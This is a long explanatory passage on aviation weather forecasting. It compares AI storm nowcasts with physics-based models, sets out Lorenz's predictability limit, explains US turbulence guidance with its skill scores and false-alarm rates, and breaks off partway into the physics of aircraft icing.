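Carpenter and colleagues trained NOAA's experimental HRRRCast on almost nine years of HRRR analyses, which are HRRR's hourly estimates of the current weather. HRRRCast also uses forecasts from a global model. More than 90 percent of the training samples contained only weak radar echoes or light rain, so ordinary training would have taught the model mainly about harmless weather. The developers therefore weighted errors on the strongest echoes and heaviest rain up to three times as much.

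NowcastNet, an older AI model, forecasts rain from radar estimates of rainfall. One part predicts how the rain will move and strengthen or weaken, and another adds fine detail. Its designers intended it for forecasts of up to three hours. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) extended NowcastNet's forecasts to 24 hours by feeding the model's output back in as input, but the rain bands drifted and faded after about six hours.

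### How quickly the forecasts lose skill

Meteorologists give reflectivity, the strength of a radar echo, in dBZ, a scale on which every 10 units means a tenfold stronger echo. An echo of 40 dBZ indicates moderate to heavy rain, and one of 55 dBZ very heavy rain or hail. To score a forecast of such echoes, they count hits, misses and false alarms. From these they work out the detection rate and the success ratio, which is the share of forecast echoes that turned out to be real. One number combines the two:

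critical success index = hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms).

A forecast with 60 hits, 20 misses and 20 false alarms has a detection rate and a success ratio of 75 percent each, and a critical success index of 0.60.

Exact matching would be harsh, since a storm forecast 10 km from its true position counts as both a miss and a false alarm. Pathak and colleagues therefore asked whether a strong echo occurred anywhere in a 33 km square around each point. For ensembles they used a fractions skill score. If F is the share of the square that the ensemble covers with strong echoes on average, and O is the share that strong echoes really covered, then

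score = 1 − Σ(F − O)² ÷ (ΣF² + ΣO²),

where Σ means the sum over all points. A perfect forecast scores 1, and meteorologists usually treat 0.5 as the lowest useful score.

The researchers compared StormScope with all 929 usable Warn-on-Forecast runs from March to August 2025, none of which they had used in training. They first corrected Warn-on-Forecast's tendency to produce too many heavy echoes.

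| Measure | Model | 30 min | 60 min | 120 min | 180 min |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Detection rate, 40 dBZ | StormScope | 75% | 64% | 50% | 40% |
| | Warn-on-Forecast | 47% | 40% | 34% | 33% |
| Success ratio, 40 dBZ | StormScope | 75% | 65% | 53% | 46% |
| | Warn-on-Forecast | 55% | 48% | 45% | 44% |
| Critical success index, 40 dBZ | StormScope | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| | Warn-on-Forecast | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
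| Critical success index, 55 dBZ | StormScope | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| | Warn-on-Forecast | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Fractions skill score, 55 dBZ | StormScope | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| | Warn-on-Forecast | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

StormScope is much more skillful than Warn-on-Forecast at first, but its skill declines faster, so the two models are nearly equal at three hours. Its forecasts of 40 dBZ echoes have a useful fractions skill score for 160 minutes, compared with 80 minutes for Warn-on-Forecast. Its forecasts of 55 dBZ echoes are useful by the same measure for about an hour, while Warn-on-Forecast never reaches a useful score. At two hours, each model correctly predicts only about one in ten of the 55 dBZ echoes.

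The comparison used the same starting time for both models and did not account for how long each takes to produce a forecast. Warn-on-Forecast takes longer, so StormScope's practical lead is probably larger than its measured lead.

Forecasts that simply moved the radar picture forward, with or without STEPS, scored below StormScope at every lead time and for both echo strengths. NowcastNet's critical success index was slightly higher than StormScope's for moderate and heavy rain at all lead times, though StormScope was better at the heaviest rain for the first 100 minutes. NowcastNet's ensembles were much worse than StormScope's, and it tended to break storms into scattered fragments, a fault that scoring by 33 km squares largely hides. In a forecast for St. Louis made 110 minutes ahead, NowcastNet placed the storm about 100 km from its true position.

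At longer lead times, the exact position of an intense storm is almost unpredictable. Carpenter and colleagues compared HRRRCast with the HRRR over nearly seven months of 2026, counting a forecast as correct only if it matched the observations in the same grid square. A single HRRRCast forecast was better than the HRRR at a radar reflectivity of 20 dBZ, about equal at 30 dBZ and slightly worse at 40 dBZ. At 45 dBZ, both had a critical success index close to zero at 6, 12 and 18 hours.

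The two models also make opposite errors in the shape of storms. HRRRCast usually places storms closer to their true positions but splits them into too many pieces, while the HRRR merges separate storms. Among storm areas large enough for the HRRR to represent properly, the largest tenth in its forecasts start at about 4,500 square km, compared with about 2,500 on radar. An aircraft looking for a way between storms would tend to miss real gaps if it relied on the HRRR and find false ones if it relied on HRRRCast.

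*StormDiT* (2026) reports steadier results for an AI model, with a critical success index of about 0.2 for echoes of at least 35 dBZ throughout a six-hour forecast, on a test set of heavy rainfall in China. The echoes were weaker than those in StormScope's test and the storms were different, so this doesn't show that StormDiT is better at long range.

### Why a new cell is harder to predict

Radar can measure a thunderstorm cell's position, speed and strength only once the cell exists. Whether a new cell forms depends on small differences in moisture, temperature and rising air, most of which go unmeasured because they occur in the gaps between instruments.

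Pathak and colleagues tracked individual storms to measure how a storm's age affects detection. Of the storms that were at least an hour old when the forecast began, StormScope detected 90 percent or more at lead times up to 50 minutes. Warn-on-Forecast never reached 90 percent. For storms that were 110 minutes old, StormScope's detection rate stayed above 70 percent for 140 minutes. StormScope uses only the past hour of data, so a longer record of the older storms cannot explain its higher detection rate for them. The researchers suggest that older storms more often belong to large, organised systems, which change more predictably.

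For new storms, a forecast counted as a hit only if it produced the storm in about the right place and within ten minutes of the right time. StormScope clearly beat Warn-on-Forecast on storms that developed a 45 dBZ echo within 20 minutes of the start of the forecast. Both models did worse on storms that formed later.

The researchers attribute part of StormScope's success to satellite images, which show cumulus clouds growing before they produce much rain, and to the first weak radar echoes. If that is right, the model mostly recognises cells that have already begun to grow. That helps an aircraft a few minutes away, but not a dispatcher choosing a route two hours ahead.

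SQ321's cloud had begun to grow by 07:40, more than nine minutes before the turbulence. StormScope computes each ten-minute step in about half a minute, so a model like it could have produced a forecast for 07:50 in time if the satellite image had reached it quickly and the forecast had reached the aircraft. Whether it would have predicted such fast growth is unknown. StormScope was trained on data from the dense US radar network, and much of the world's airspace, including nearly all of it over oceans, has no comparable radar coverage.

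### Lorenz's argument for a limit

In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that better models and instruments cannot extend storm forecasts indefinitely. He proposed that some fluids follow exact laws, yet no observer can distinguish them from fluids that behave partly at random. In such a fluid, two states that differ by a tiny measurement error become completely different within a limited time, and reducing the initial error cannot extend that time beyond a certain point.

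Forecast errors spread between eddies, the swirling motions of many sizes that make up turbulent air. An error in a small eddy soon causes errors in eddies twice as large, which cause errors in eddies twice as large again. Lorenz assumed that each step takes about as long as the eddy needs to turn over once. *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024) sets out this assumption and contrasts it with a theory by the mathematical physicist David Ruelle, in which the smallest eddies control how fast errors grow.

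Small eddies turn over faster than large ones. In fully developed turbulence, an eddy of size L takes roughly

turnover time = L^(2/3) ÷ EDR,

where L is in metres, the time is in seconds and EDR is the eddy dissipation rate. Take an EDR of 0.1, a little over half the level at which a light aircraft experiences moderate turbulence. An eddy 1 km across then turns over in 100 ÷ 0.1 = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. One 10 km across, about the width of SQ321's updraft, takes 464 ÷ 0.1 = 4,640 seconds, or about 77 minutes.

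Halving an eddy's size multiplies its turnover time by 0.63. An error that starts in an extremely small eddy and works its way up to 10 km therefore takes

77 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) ≈ 77 × 2.7 ≈ 209 minutes,

or about three and a half hours. The series has infinitely many terms, but its sum is finite. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* identifies this as the difference between Lorenz's 1969 argument and ordinary chaos, in which a small enough starting error can always buy more time.

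The same sum shows that extra detail would help little. If instruments measured everything down to 1 km and nothing smaller, errors would grow from 1 km to 10 km in about two and three-quarter hours. Measuring every smaller eddy perfectly would add at most 17 × 2.7, or about 45, minutes to that time.

These order-of-magnitude figures assume that an error doubles in size in exactly one turnover, that the same law of turbulence holds from the smallest eddies up to 10 km, and that the EDR is the same everywhere. The formula also leaves out condensing moisture, which supplies much of a real storm's energy. The air in a storm can be far rougher than in the example. At an EDR of 0.27, where a 777 experiences moderate turbulence, all the times are 2.7 times shorter, and errors reach 10 km in about 77 minutes.

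### Who disputes it

Most objections concern Lorenz's model more than the general idea. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection is that Lorenz used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a distribution of energy among eddies that does not suit such flow at the scale of large weather systems. With the distribution that theory and observation favour at that scale, small eddies turn over no faster than large ones. Each halving of the scale of the initial error would then add as much forecast time as the one before, and the total would have no limit.

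*Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) goes further and finds that in two-dimensional flow, interactions among many eddies can make large motions more predictable. Both criticisms matter most for weather systems hundreds or thousands of kilometres wide, which are much wider than they are tall. A thunderstorm is about as tall as it is wide, so its air moves in three dimensions and small eddies do turn over faster than large ones.

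Durran and Gingrich (2014) raise a more relevant objection. In ensemble forecasts of two winter storms, they found that the starting errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. Forecasts of smaller features may therefore often fail because they start with slightly wrong large-scale weather, before errors from tiny eddies have time to grow. If so, better measurements of wind and moisture across a region could improve storm forecasts more than finer detail inside the clouds. However, the study did not cover thunderstorms, and its finding does not rule out Lorenz's limit for forecasts whose large-scale errors are small.

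Experimental evidence also supports Lorenz. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) searched measurements of a turbulent flow for pairs of nearly identical moments and tracked how they diverged. The differences grew exponentially at first and then more slowly, in the stages Lorenz had expected. *Chaotic measures* cites another finding that supports him. The largest eddies stay predictable for about the same time however small the smallest eddies are, as a finite sum implies.

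### Has AI moved the limit?

AI forecasts have come closer to Lorenz's limit, but nothing in the results suggests that they have moved it. The limit comes from the air itself and applies to every forecasting method. A better method can make useful forecasts for more of the time the limit allows. StormScope starts directly from observations, so it avoids the slow development of storms inside a physical model and the model's crude treatment of rain and ice. Its advantage should therefore be largest at the start of the forecast and shrink later, and the scores fit that pattern.

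StormScope and Warn-on-Forecast meet at about three hours, but that may not be the limit of prediction, because StormScope may lose skill through its own design. It uses each prediction as input for the next, so its mistakes accumulate, and its ensemble becomes too narrow at longer lead times. It also has no information about the larger weather pattern beyond its radar and satellite images. Pathak and colleagues propose adding this information to extend the forecast beyond two hours, which should help if Durran and Gingrich are right about large-scale errors.

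The turnover formula also suggests that forecasts have room to improve. For the 33 km squares in the StormScope test, it gives nearly eight hours at an EDR of 0.1 and just under three at 0.27. StormScope's 160 minutes of useful skill for heavy rain is shorter than both, but the formula is too rough to estimate from it how much of the difference anyone could recover. For a single cell 10 km across, the formula gives three and a half hours and 77 minutes at the same EDRs, so there is much less to gain.

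### Average scores and the one cell in the way

A good average score is weak evidence that a forecast will catch the cell that endangers a particular aircraft. Pathak and colleagues calculated their main scores by counting points on a map, so a broad rain area contributes much more than an isolated cell. When they tracked storms individually, they ignored any with a strong-echo area of 108 square km or less. SQ321's updraft, if it was round, covered about 71 square km. A cloud's echo can be wider than its updraft, but a young cloud may produce little echo at all, and missing it would then not lower a forecast's score.

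Like airborne radar, the scores measure rain, not turbulence. An airliner may be safe cruising far above a 40 dBZ echo but in danger from a dry cloud top at 37,000 feet. StormScope predicts infrared satellite images, which could be used to estimate cloud-top height, but the comparison with Warn-on-Forecast covered only radar echoes. StormScope does not predict wind speed or hail size.

Meteorologists picked the roughly 60 test days because they expected severe weather, which is another reason for caution. On ordinary days strong storms are rarer, so a larger share of warnings would probably be false, and an aircraft that flies every day would face that higher rate.

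Probabilities for rare events are also hard to get right. Carpenter and colleagues compared HRRRCast with an older US ensemble that the Weather Service planned to retire when the RRFS arrived. When the older ensemble gave its highest probabilities of more than an inch of rain in three hours, that much rain fell only about 16 percent of the time, compared with about 39 percent for HRRRCast. For lighter rain, the older ensemble's probabilities were more reliable.

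This affects any aircraft that turns away at a fixed probability. In the StormScope test, both models' ensembles gave probabilities above 40 percent for a 55 dBZ echo at a given point too rarely for the researchers to plot. An aircraft with a 50 percent threshold would almost never turn away from the most intense storms, even though the forecasts had some skill at predicting them. The threshold would have to be much lower, and whoever set it would need to know how often storms followed a 10 or 20 percent forecast from that model at that lead time.

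## The US turbulence forecast and its 15-minute update

Storm forecasts predict where rain will fall, but air can also be rough where there is no rain. The United States therefore has a separate turbulence forecast, Graphical Turbulence Guidance (GTG), which estimates how rough the air will be up to 18 hours ahead. On 30 July 2026 the National Weather Service added the GTG Nowcast (GTGN), which corrects that forecast every 15 minutes using new observations. Such forecasts are fairly good at separating risky air from calm air, but strong turbulence is so rare that most warnings about a particular stretch of a route will probably be false.

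### Why the model cannot show the eddies

The eddies that shake an airliner are roughly 100 metres to 1 km across. At SQ321's speed of 257 metres per second, an aircraft crosses one in 0.4 to 4 seconds, so each one causes a jolt. Crossing a wave 20 km long takes more than a minute, which gives the autopilot time to follow the rise and fall.

GTG gets its weather from the HRRR, whose grid squares are 3 km wide. An eddy 1 km across fits inside one square, for which the model has only one wind value at each level. The model needs about seven squares across a feature to represent it properly, so the squares would have to be about 140 metres wide to show this eddy. Halving the width of the squares takes about eight times as much computing, because there are four times as many squares and the time steps must be half as long. Making them 21 times narrower would take about 9,000 (21³) times as much,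 even without extra vertical levels.

In *A Generalized Richardson Number Diagnostic for Turbulence in the Free Atmosphere*, Foudad, Teixeira and colleagues (2026) see no prospect of forecasting such eddies directly. Even with a faster computer, Lorenz's limit would restrict forecasts of an eddy 1 km across to about 45 minutes ahead at an eddy dissipation rate of 0.1.

Meteorologists look for the larger features that produce turbulence. Small eddies get their energy from larger motions, so where the wind changes strongly over tens of kilometres, the air is often breaking up into eddies. This method can identify a region where jolts are likely, but not exactly where or when a single jolt will occur.

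### Measuring the air and not the ride

GTG and GTGN both give their results as an eddy dissipation rate (EDR). Large eddies break up into smaller ones until friction turns their motion into heat. If ε is the energy that each kilogram of air loses this way every second, then

EDR = ε^(1/3).

At an EDR of 0.1, a kilogram of air loses 0.001 watts, and at 0.3 it loses 0.027 watts. The cube root is convenient because the jolts a given aircraft receives are roughly proportional to it. Foudad and colleagues classify turbulence as light from 0.10, moderate from 0.20 and severe from 0.30, though other researchers use thresholds as high as 0.45.

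Many airliners measure EDR automatically. Software on board samples the vertical wind eight times a second, analyses the samples in ten-second segments and produces an EDR estimate every minute, or about every 15 km at SQ321's speed. The US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) began developing this system in the early 1990s, using sensors and radios already on the aircraft. By 2010 about 170 aircraft carried it, according to Cornman and Meymaris (2010).

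A small propeller aircraft and a Boeing 747 should measure the same EDR in the same air, but the small one will have a much rougher ride. Robert Sharman, who helped develop GTG, told the flight-planning company ForeFlight (2015) that NCAR could not make a separate forecast for every type of aircraft. Users have to convert the EDR themselves, and UCAR's *GTGN Semi Operational Data Feed User Guide* provides tables for light, medium and heavy aircraft. Gisinger and colleagues' thresholds for moderate turbulence are 0.18 for a light aircraft and about 0.27 for a heavy one, so an EDR of 0.2 means moderate turbulence for the light aircraft but only light turbulence for the heavy one.

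People often don't know how to make this conversion. In an FAA survey about an earlier version of GTG, only 4 of 15 pilots and forecasters knew how to apply the forecast to their own aircraft. Software would apply the right limit every time, once someone had worked it out. Finding the limit for a small drone would take new tests, because the three weight classes are based on ordinary aircraft and are a poor guide to how a drone weighing a few kilograms responds to a gust.

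### Two indicators of rough air

An indicator is a number that forecasters calculate from a model's wind and temperature to estimate where turbulence is likely. One of the oldest is the Richardson number. In stable air, a parcel of air pushed upwards is heavier than its surroundings and sinks back, which suppresses turbulence. Wind shear, a difference in wind between one height and the next, makes the layers roll over each other. The Richardson number compares the two effects:

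Ri = N² ÷ S²,

where N² measures how stable the air is and S is the change of wind with height. In theory, turbulence can develop when Ri falls below 0.25. If N² is 0.0001 and the wind changes by 10 metres per second over 1 km of height, then S is 0.01 and Ri is 1. Doubling the shear reduces Ri to 0.25.

In practice a forecast has to warn well before Ri gets that low. Foudad and colleagues calculated Ri from past weather on a grid with squares about 31 km wide, and found that warning whenever it was below 2.165 gave the best balance between detections and false alarms. The threshold is probably this high because the grid averages out thin layers of strong shear, which makes the calculated Ri too high.

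A second indicator, called TI1, multiplies the vertical shear by the deformation, which measures how strongly the wind stretches and distorts the air horizontally:

TI1 = S × D, with D = √[(∂u/∂x − ∂v/∂y)² + (∂v/∂x + ∂u/∂y)²].

Here u is the eastward wind and v the northward wind, while x and y are distances east and north. The first bracket measures stretching and the second sideways shear. Suppose S is again 0.01 and the only horizontal change is in the eastward wind, which increases by 6 metres per second over 100 km towards the north. Then D is 0.00006 and TI1 is 6 × 10⁻⁷, just above 5.4 × 10⁻⁷, the warning threshold that Foudad and colleagues found worked best.

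The Richardson number leaves out horizontal changes in the wind, so it can miss turbulence that TI1 catches. Foudad and colleagues propose a new version that adds deformation and divergence (horizontal spreading) to the shear:

new Ri = N² ÷ [S² + 5,000 × (D² + divergence²)].

The factor of 5,000 is needed because the horizontal terms are tens of thousands of times smaller than S². The researchers tried many values and chose the one that best matched aircraft reports. On 10 January 2024, the areas flagged by the new version contained 91 percent of the 105 reports of moderate or worse turbulence, compared with 64 percent for the old version. The new version also did better on the two other days the researchers mapped.

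### Combining the indicators

GTG calculates many indicators, which have different units and ranges. Sharman and Pearson, in *Prediction of energy dissipation rates for aviation turbulence. Part I*, criticised the older practice of choosing a separate limit for each indicator and labelling everything above it "moderate" or "severe", because those labels depend on the aircraft. They converted every indicator to EDR instead. If I is the value of an indicator, the conversion is

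ln EDR = a + b × ln I.

The developers choose a and b so that the converted values have the same average and spread, on the logarithmic scale, as EDR measurements from aircraft. An unusually high indicator value then becomes an equally unusual EDR. For example, if a typical EDR is 0.05 and each standard deviation above it multiplies it by 1.7, an indicator value two standard deviations above its own average becomes 0.05 × 1.7², or about 0.14.

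GTG then takes a weighted average of the indicators. If three indicators give 0.14, 0.22 and 0.18, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the forecast is 0.17. According to NCAR's *Graphical Turbulence Product (GTG-3)*, the weights depend on how well each indicator has matched the latest aircraft reports, and the combination scores better than any single indicator.

The Weather Service introduced the fourth version of GTG on 30 March 2026 as part of the Domestic Aviation Forecast System (DAFS), which also forecasts icing. The previous version used a 13 km grid and did not cover turbulence inside storm clouds. According to the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Domestic Aviation Forecast System (DAFS) v1.0* (2026), the new version runs every hour on the HRRR's 3 km grid and gives a forecast for each of the next 18 hours over the 48 contiguous states. It has separate fields for clear-air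 turbulence, turbulence from wind flowing over mountains and convectively induced turbulence inside clouds, plus the highest value at each altitude and in the whole column of air. It uses different indicators near the ground, in the weather layer above and in the stratosphere.

*New Capabilities of the Graphical Turbulence Guidance (GTG) Product* describes how the developers made the new in-cloud field. They scaled several indicators to EDR measurements from aircraft and ground radar, then combined those that performed best. Because the field depends on where the HRRR places storms, a storm forecast 50 km too far east will put the forecast turbulence 50 km too far east as well.

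GTG also gives only one EDR for each point, without a probability. An aircraft could receive the same value of 0.25 whether nearly all the indicators agreed on it or half showed calm air. The FAA plans to add probabilities to the global version of GTG.

### Correcting the forecast with observations

GTGN starts with the GTG forecast for the current time, which is one or two hours old, and adjusts it towards recent observations. It uses five kinds:

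- Airliners send automatic EDR reports, which need no conversion.
- Pilots describe turbulence in their own reports, and GTGN converts their words to an EDR.
- Ground radars detect turbulence in rain as airborne ones do. Software turns their measurements into an EDR every five minutes, on a grid 2 km wide and 3,000 feet deep.
- Lightning detectors locate active storms, where the air is likely to be rough.
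- Weather stations, mostly at airports, report gusts near the ground.

The result covers the contiguous states in 3 km squares at 51 levels, the lowest at 100 feet and the rest every 1,000 feet up to 50,000, according to the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Graphical Turbulence Guidance Nowcast (GTGN)* (2026). Pilots can view it on a website in flight. An automated aircraft could use the numbers directly. Each file for the whole country is about 31 megabytes, so a ground station would probably send only the part along the route. Merket reports that NCAR is working on a global version.

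Radar and lightning data improve the nowcast in and around storms, and weather stations improve it near the ground. In clear air at cruising altitude, only data from aircraft can correct the forecast. If no aircraft has flown through a patch of turbulence recently, the nowcast there is the same as the forecast.

GTGN also describes the air as it is now. At SQ321's speed, an aircraft flies about 230 km in the 15 minutes between updates. That matters little for a patch of clear-air turbulence that lasts several hours, but a convective cell can grow into the aircraft's path in that time, and GTGN does not predict that growth. The Weather Service says GTGN does not replace the turbulence warnings its forecasters write.

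### How well turbulence forecasts score

Researchers usually judge turbulence forecasts by the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve shows how the detection rate and the false-positive rate rise together as the warning threshold is lowered. The AUC is the chance that the forecast gives a higher value to a randomly chosen turbulent case than to a randomly chosen calm one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect forecast gives 1.

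The nowcast "considerably" outperformed the forecast by this measure in the original test, reported in *Prediction of energy dissipation rates for aviation turbulence. Part II* (Pearson and Sharman, 2017). That test used an earlier version of the nowcast, without lightning data. The Weather Service's notices introducing the 2026 versions of GTG and GTGN contain no scores. Merket mentions an extensive evaluation before GTGN's launch and good experiences among pilots who tried it, but gives no figures.

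The largest recent test, by Foudad and colleagues, compared three single indicators rather than GTG itself, using 247.7 million one-minute reports that airliners sent from 2017 to 2024. For moderate or worse turbulence, the AUC was 0.82 for the old Richardson number, 0.83 for TI1 and 0.86 for the new Richardson number. GTG should do better because it combines many indicators.

Averaging the weather data over squares eight times wider lowered the AUC of the new Richardson number only from 0.855 to 0.843, so most of what this indicator detects must be large, such as the edge of a jet stream. Weather models can predict jet streams much further ahead than thunderstorms, which makes useful forecasts of clear-air turbulence possible many hours in advance. The result also suggests that GTG's change from 13 km to 3 km squares will help more with turbulence from storms and mountains than with clear-air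 turbulence, although the test did not include squares that small.

Machine learning offers another way to combine indicators. *Aviation turbulence forecasting at upper levels with machine learning techniques* (2020), by Muñoz-Esparza, Sharman and Deierling, used decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions about the weather. The study trained the trees on six-hour HRRR forecasts and EDR measurements from aircraft. The trees distinguished better between light, moderate and severe turbulence. They also make it easier to build a turbulence forecast for a new weather model, which the Weather Service will need when it retires the HRRR. The FAA plans to use AI in the next version of GTG, according to its *Turbulence*.

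Gökdeniz and Ülkü (2026), in *Predictive Modeling of High-Altitude Clear Air Turbulence in the United States*, trained similar models on pilot reports from 2022 to 2024. Their best model had an AUC of 0.904, close to the 0.906 they list as the highest for the 2020 study. Adding aircraft data such as drag and wing loading raised the detection rate for moderate to severe turbulence from 84.5 to 86.6 percent.

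There are good reasons to doubt that this model would do as well in service. It used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that includes observations from the time of each report, so it was not forecasting. The researchers also split the reports at random into training and test sets, so two pilots' reports of the same patch of turbulence could end up in different sets, which makes the test easier. The most useful inputs were longitude and latitude. Gökdeniz and Ülkü attribute this to mountains and regional weather, but the model may partly have learned where pilots file reports. For instance, reports cluster around New York, where a leading turbulence indicator did not show an unusual amount of turbulence.

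### Why most warnings are false

How many warnings are right also depends on how common turbulence is. Take 10,000 hypothetical stretches of a route, of which 1 percent, or 100, are turbulent. A forecast with a detection rate of 80 percent catches 80 of them. With a false-positive rate of 10 percent, it also flags 990 of the 9,900 calm stretches. The share of warnings that are right is

80 ÷ (80 + 990) = 7.5 percent.

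A warning still raises the chance of turbulence on any stretch from 1 percent, the chance without a forecast, to 7.5 percent. A forecast of calm air lowers it to 0.2 percent. A captain who switches on the seat-belt sign at every warning has it on for about 11 percent of the flight and protects people from 80 percent of the turbulence. An aircraft that detours at every warning makes about 13 detours for each turbulent stretch it avoids.

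Turbulence of any strength is rarer in practice than in this example. Of the reports that Foudad and colleagues used, 0.71 percent showed at least light turbulence, 0.08 percent moderate or worse, and 0.01 percent severe. The table applies the published detection and false-positive rates first to the share of turbulence in each test and then to a share of 1 percent.

| Method | Turbulent share of test | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Warnings right in test | Warnings right at 1% |
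|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hypothetical forecast | 1% | 80% | 10% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Old Richardson number (Foudad and colleagues) | 0.08% | 71% | 21% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| TI1 (Foudad and colleagues) | 0.08% | 72% | 19% | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| New Richardson number (Foudad and colleagues) | 0.08% | 76% | 21% | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| Machine learning (Gökdeniz and Ülkü) | 50% | 81% | 15% | 84% | 5.1% |

Gökdeniz and Ülkü balanced their data so that half the cases were turbulent, which is a common way to train a model. In that test, 84 percent of the warnings were right. If turbulence occurred on 1 percent of stretches and the detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, only 5 percent of the warnings would be right.

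In the test by Foudad and colleagues, about one in 350 warnings from the new Richardson number was correct. This is a severe measure because turbulence is patchy, and an aircraft may fly through calm minutes inside a region correctly marked as risky. The thresholds also weighted detection and false-positive rates equally, and a stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more turbulence. Even so, an automated system that treated every warning as certain would make most of its detours around calm air.

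### What a 90 percent accuracy claim can mean

Companies that sell turbulence forecasts to airlines may advertise a single accuracy figure. DoNews' *AI系统提升湍流预测准确率至90%助力航空安全* (2026), a short Chinese news item labeled as AI-written, reports that a system called SkyPath predicts moderate or worse turbulence up to 24 hours ahead with about 90 percent accuracy, and that its users include United Airlines and Japan Airlines. The item does not define accuracy, so the figure could mean three very different things.

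Accuracy could mean the share of all forecasts that were right, whether they predicted turbulence or calm. The hypothetical forecast above correctly predicts 80 turbulent stretches and 8,910 calm ones, so its accuracy is 89.9 percent, although more than nine in ten of its warnings are false. On the same stretches, a forecast that never predicted turbulence would be 99 percent accurate.

It could also be the detection rate, which is easy to raise by warning more often. Or it could mean that 90 percent of warnings are right, which would be extraordinary. With turbulence on 1 percent of stretches and a detection rate of 80 percent, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09 percent, less than a hundredth of the rate in the example. A buyer needs the detection rate, the false-positive rate and the share of turbulent cases in the test to tell these meanings apart.

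DoNews also reports that flights using SkyPath met about half as much moderate or worse turbulence, and that pilots could switch on the seat-belt sign 10 to 13 minutes earlier. Halving turbulence encounters would matter more to an airline than any accuracy score. But DoNews does not say which flights the researchers compared, and flights with and without the system may have differed in route, season or altitude.

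### Turbulence that no aircraft reports

The reports used to test a forecast come from aircraft whose crews were trying to avoid turbulence. Foudad and colleagues note that some flights in their data may have changed course to avoid known rough air, and that an area with few reports is not necessarily calm.

This would distort the hypothetical forecast's scores. Suppose half the aircraft with a warning turn away, whether or not the warning is right. Of the 80 turbulent stretches the forecast caught, aircraft fly through and report only 40. They still report all 20 it missed, so the detection rate appears to be 40 out of 60, or 67 percent, instead of 80. Half the false alarms also go unreported, so the false-positive rate appears to be 5 percent instead of 10. Turbulence seems to occur on 0.6 percent of stretches instead of 1 percent. The share of warnings that are right stays at 7.5 percent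 only because crews in this example heed right and wrong warnings equally often. If they turn away more often from the strongest turbulence, for example because they can also see a storm, the warnings will look worse than they are.

The missing reports affect the forecast as well as its score, because GTG's developers use reports to set its weights. The FAA says GTG is more accurate during the day and where there is more traffic. A cargo aircraft flying at night on a quiet route would have a less reliable forecast and few recent reports to correct it.

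Airlines can reduce the problem by sharing their measurements. Their trade association, IATA, runs the Turbulence Aware platform, which collects automatic EDR reports, removes the airline's identity and passes them to the other members within moments. In 2019 about 1,450 aircraft sent 19 million reports, and by 2025 this had grown to 3,344 aircraft and 64 million reports. Each report gives the time, position, altitude, wind, temperature, and average and highest EDR, so dispatchers and software can use it without interpreting a pilot's description.

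Shared reports are especially useful over oceans and in countries without a dense radar network. The data Foudad and colleagues used came mostly from US airlines, so reports from other airlines would also let researchers test forecasts over more of the world. Because the software measures smooth air as well as rough air, it can show that a warning was false or that turbulence has gone. This still requires another aircraft to fly through the same place, but nobody has to ask its crew for a report.

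But more aircraft on the same routes will not fill every gap. Airliners spend most of their time at cruising altitude on busy routes, so they provide little information about the low altitudes where small drones fly. Automation could also make the avoidance bias worse. Human crews respond differently to the same forecast, so some fly through air that others avoid. If every aircraft in an automated fleet turned away at the same EDR, none would report from air above that threshold, and the fleet's operator could not learn how many detours were unnecessary.

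## Icing forecasts and two ATR 72 accidents

Pilots usually get more warning of icing than of turbulence, because forecasters can often say hours ahead which layer of air may cause it, and a dangerous amount of ice takes minutes to build up. Yet two ATR 72s, which are twin-propeller regional airliners, crashed after collecting ice where forecasters had predicted it. American Eagle flight 4184 crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994 because of unusually large drops that neither the forecasters nor the crew had identified. Before Voepass flight 2283 crashed at Vinhedo, Brazil, in 2024, forecasters had warned of severe icing and the aircraft's alerts had worked, but the crew did not act on them. Automation could therefore have helped far more on the Voepass flight than on the American Eagle flight.

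### Why drops stay liquid below freezing

Water molecules readily join an existing ice crystal but rarely form a new one by chance, so a small drop of pure water can stay liquid down to about −38 °C. Dust and other particles can start freezing at higher temperatures, but few do so just below 0 °C. At −10 °C, a litre of cloud may hold 100,000 drops and less than one suitable particle. The drops freeze on an aircraft because its surface and any ice already on it give crystals a place to grow.

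Temperature and humidity are not enough to predict whether an aircraft will collect ice. Saturated air at −10 °C may contain supercooled drops, snow or both. If there is a lot of snow, the crystals take up the available water and the drops shrink, so little liquid is left to freeze onto a wing. If the cloud is mostly liquid, the danger also depends on how much water it holds and how large the drops are.

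Freezing also takes time, because it releases heat. Warming a gram of water by 1 °C takes 4.2 joules, while freezing it releases 334. When a drop at −3 °C hits a wing, the share that can freeze before the rest warms to 0 °C is

3 × 4.2 ÷ 334 = 3.8 percent.

When a supercooled drop hits a wing at −20 °C, 25 percent of its water freezes at once. The rest freezes only as the passing air carries heat away, and until then it can run back along the wing. Less of the drop freezes at once when the air is only slightly below freezing, so ice is more likely to form far back on the wing.

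### How drop size decides where ice forms

Air parts in front of a wing and flows around it. Small drops mostly follow the air, while large ones keep going and hit the wing. In the simplest law of drag, a drop moving through still air travels this far before it stops:

distance = ρd²V ÷ 18μ,

where ρ is the density of water, d the drop's diameter, V its starting speed and μ the viscosity of the air. At 90 metres per second, roughly the speed of an ATR waiting to land, the formula gives 12 cm for a drop 20 microns across (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). For a drop of 100 microns it gives 2.9 metres. The formula overstates both distances, because drag on a fast drop is stronger than this law assumes, but the large drop still travels much further.

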